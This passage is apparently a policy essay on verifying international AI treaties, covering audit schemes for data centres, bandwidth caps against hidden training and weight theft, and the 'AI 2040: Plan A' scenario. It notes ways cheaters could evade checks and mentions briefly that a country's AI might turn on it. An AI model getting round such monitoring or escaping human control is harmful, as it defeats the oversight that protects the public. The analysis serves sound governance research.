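1. Everything that leaves a data centre travels through an optical cable. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, sends a copy to a computer that belongs to the inspecting country.
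2. That computer turns each output into a short fingerprint and sends only the fingerprints home. The data centre's owner checks that the messages contain nothing else.
3. The inspecting country picks some fingerprints and demands an audit.
4. In a sealed room on the site, computers from both sides repeat the calculation using the original request and the model's weights. Only the verdict leaves the room.

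If n randomly chosen audits find no violations, inspectors can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 3/n of the traffic. So 300 audits a day would limit cheating to about 1%, and 10,000 would limit it to 0.03%, however large the data centre is. But in a centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work occupies about 1,000 chips, so enforcing a rule on very small training runs would require far more audits. The scheme is still at an early stage.

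This method suits a finished model that answers customers, because each request has a clear beginning and end. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so an audit might require the whole centre to repeat a long stretch of work. One option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at ten megabytes a second. Answers to customers are tiny by comparison. The limit would slow secret training but not make it impossible, because a cheat could use newer training methods that exchange updates only occasionally.

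The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what countries might want to confirm, such as whether a developer ran the promised safety tests and what the results were. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that countries could have workable checks on large data centres within a few years. But it finds severe barriers to checking AI in mobile devices and weapons.

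Countries enforcing a treaty could fail to detect smuggled chips and small hidden data centres. They could also miss a better training method that a researcher remembers, or a model that improves after training because users give it better tools. A treaty could therefore slow the largest training runs fairly reliably, but it would become less effective as smaller runs became more dangerous.

Very few people are working on these problems. About 40 attended a Future of Life Institute workshop on verification, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. IFP wants CAISI and industry to form a research consortium and build a fully verifiable data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* recommends that an independent team attack verification systems and publish its results, including failures. Amodo makes verification hardware and would profit from the work, but a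 rival government would need to see the failures published before it trusted the equipment. The research is also worth funding before anyone wants a treaty, because the equipment would take several years to develop and a president might need it sooner.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Supporters of verification often point to nuclear arms control. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspections worked even though the two governments distrusted each other. Advanced chips also resemble enriched uranium because they are scarce, hard to make and necessary for the most dangerous systems.

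The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker once a model exists. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it wherever there are enough chips, whereas a stolen warhead can't be copied. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing needed for a given AI capability may halve every year or so. Inspectors also cannot treat the presence of chips as suspicious, because hospitals and banks use the same ones as weapons programmes.

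In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that a country's own AI might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. He adds that a president could use superintelligence to gain power at home in a way that no president could use nuclear weapons. In the two-country example, both dangers lower the value of racing alone, so countries might be more willing to seek an AI agreement than a nuclear one, even though an AI agreement is harder to check.

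### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most detailed design for such an agreement is "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026. It recommends a course of action to governments without predicting that they will follow it. Under the plan, the United States and China, and eventually every country with a major AI programme, would declare their computing power and pause new training runs. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint rules that forbid AI systems from rapidly improving AI. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years.

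The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Customer centres could run only approved models, and users' conversations could stay largely private. Training and experiments would happen in research centres that both governments monitor. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also sets three risk tiers for the use of AI:

| Tier | Use | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI that does AI research | Runs only inside monitored research centres |
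| High | Work in dangerous areas, such as engineered pandemics or building robots and chips | Operators must keep records |
| Lower | Most business and personal use | Filters against misuse, with complete privacy only for models behind the frontier |

This is a sensible use of tiers because a doctor asking about a diagnosis and a company automating its laboratory would face very different rules, even if they used the same model.

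The plan calls for "total research transparency", under which companies would publish nearly all their methods, code and experiments, but not their models' weights. Outside researchers could then find mistakes in a company's safety case, and companies would have less reason to race for better training methods, because rivals would see them at once. Research centres would be limited to sending out about one megabyte of data a second, which would be useful only alongside other security measures. At that rate, a thief would need about 12 days to steal a terabyte of weights using the whole connection, and more than three years if the theft were hidden in 1% of the traffic.

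Publishing methods would also help anyone with a secret project. One very rough estimate, from people who say they aren't security experts, is that about 67% of new methods would leak under total transparency, compared with 47% if auditors released edited reports and 14% if researchers could not leave the site. They accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects, and because they would limit the discovery of new methods in the first place. That judgement is open to doubt, because a government can correct a bad regulation but can't make a dangerous method secret again after it is published.

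*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. If open research used 20% of the world's computing and a secret project had the entire undeclared 1%, the project would have a twentieth as much as the open researchers. During a complete pause, however, it would have no competition. This is one of the paper's two reasons for preferring slow, open research to a permanent halt. The other is that treaties end, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years.

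If the agreement collapsed, the extra chips built in the meantime would make a new race faster. To ensure that these chips could be destroyed, the plan would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. This might deter cheating, but by then hospitals and businesses worldwide could depend on those centres. Destroying them would remove many of AI's benefits just when relations were at their worst, and each government might doubt that the other would do it.

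The authors think the plan would preserve most of the benefits in the meantime. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work and a public dividend provides income. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. That would be an extraordinary risk to accept in any other field, but he defends it because he thinks the present race will more likely than not end in loss of control. Readers who find that estimate too high have much less reason to want the plan.

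A more limited alternative is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips and limit the computation (FLOP) used in each training run, while people kept the AI they already use safely. The draft acknowledges drawbacks, including costs to industry and financial markets and the risk that inspections leak secrets. Because the treaty would allow no large training runs, inspectors would need to see less than under Plan A, but patients and researchers would wait longer for anything that requires a better model.

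### Martin and Kelly's model

Martin and Kelly argue that restraint is rational and, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), that countries can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that they can verify, report and independently audit. This is a good starting point because American state laws already include duties to report and, in Illinois, to pay for audits. An international agreement could build on these laws without moving data centres to another country.

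Audits between rival states are harder than domestic audits because each side distrusts the other's auditors. An American auditor whom Illinois accepts will not reassure the Chinese government, and few American companies would let a Chinese auditor read their records. The auditors might have to come from a neutral country or work in mixed teams, and the technical methods above would have to limit what information they could take away. Auditors who visit every declared laboratory will still learn nothing about an undeclared one, so a system of this kind also needs chip tracking if it is to limit development as well as deployment.

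Reports and audits can start with a few companies and grow stricter, whereas Plan A requires two rival governments to accept a long list of unfamiliar measures in a short time. But audits that tighten slowly might not be strict enough by the time AI can automate its own development.

### Should domestic rules come first?

In "AI 2040", the international agreement precedes serious domestic regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Lifland and colleagues agree that this order may be better. They believe the US government could start slowing its own companies with little preparation, though they want international limits as early as possible.

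Domestic rules would give inspectors practice and reveal which measurements companies can evade. They would also provide evidence that a country intends to restrain itself. In the version of the example where racing alone is worth 3, China should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the United States will. A law that already binds American companies is better evidence of American restraint than a speech promising it.

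If one country restrains its AI development, the other may take advantage and keep racing, so that the restrained country gains nothing. A legislature can reduce this risk by making the restraint conditional. For example, a cap on research computing could loosen automatically if independent evaluators found that a foreign model had come within three months of the best American one. Such a clause protects the leader, but the rival can also see from it that catching up will end the restraint. The clause works best when the leader is far enough ahead to wait for the rival's response, which is a reason to begin talks while the domestic rule is new.

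Countries can begin sharing incident alerts and tests before they agree on anything else, because neither requires a country to give up its lead in AI.

### Access for poorer countries

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but strict rules could still determine whether they can use one. For example, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview left out most of the world. A treaty that rationed chips could make such gaps in access permanent.

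A treaty could let every country have enough chips to use AI in hospitals, schools and businesses without letting each one train a frontier model, because using a model takes far less computing than training one. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second could in theory produce a million tokens a second. In a country of 50 million people, that is about 1,700 tokens per person per day, or a little over 1,000 words. Real systems are less efficient and would produce fewer. Even at full speed, the same chips would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

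Renting access from a foreign company is cheaper still, but it leaves a country dependent on decisions made elsewhere. In June 2026, for example, customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight. Poorer countries could ask for contracts with several suppliers, guaranteed notice before any withdrawal, and local copies of models that are safe to release with open weights. Plan A goes further and would let companies in many countries catch up with the frontier.

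Access to a model is of limited use without people who can test it in local languages and conditions. Qiao and colleagues recommend sharing evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies, which would cost little compared with chips. The United Nations has discussed voluntary funds to train people for this work, but a country can't base its plans on money that donors may withdraw.

There is a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Many of those countries have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. An AI treaty would need the cooperation of countries with no frontier developers, because any of them could host a hidden data centre. If the treaty brought them inspections and shortages but no reliable access to AI, they would have little reason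 to refuse an offer to build one.
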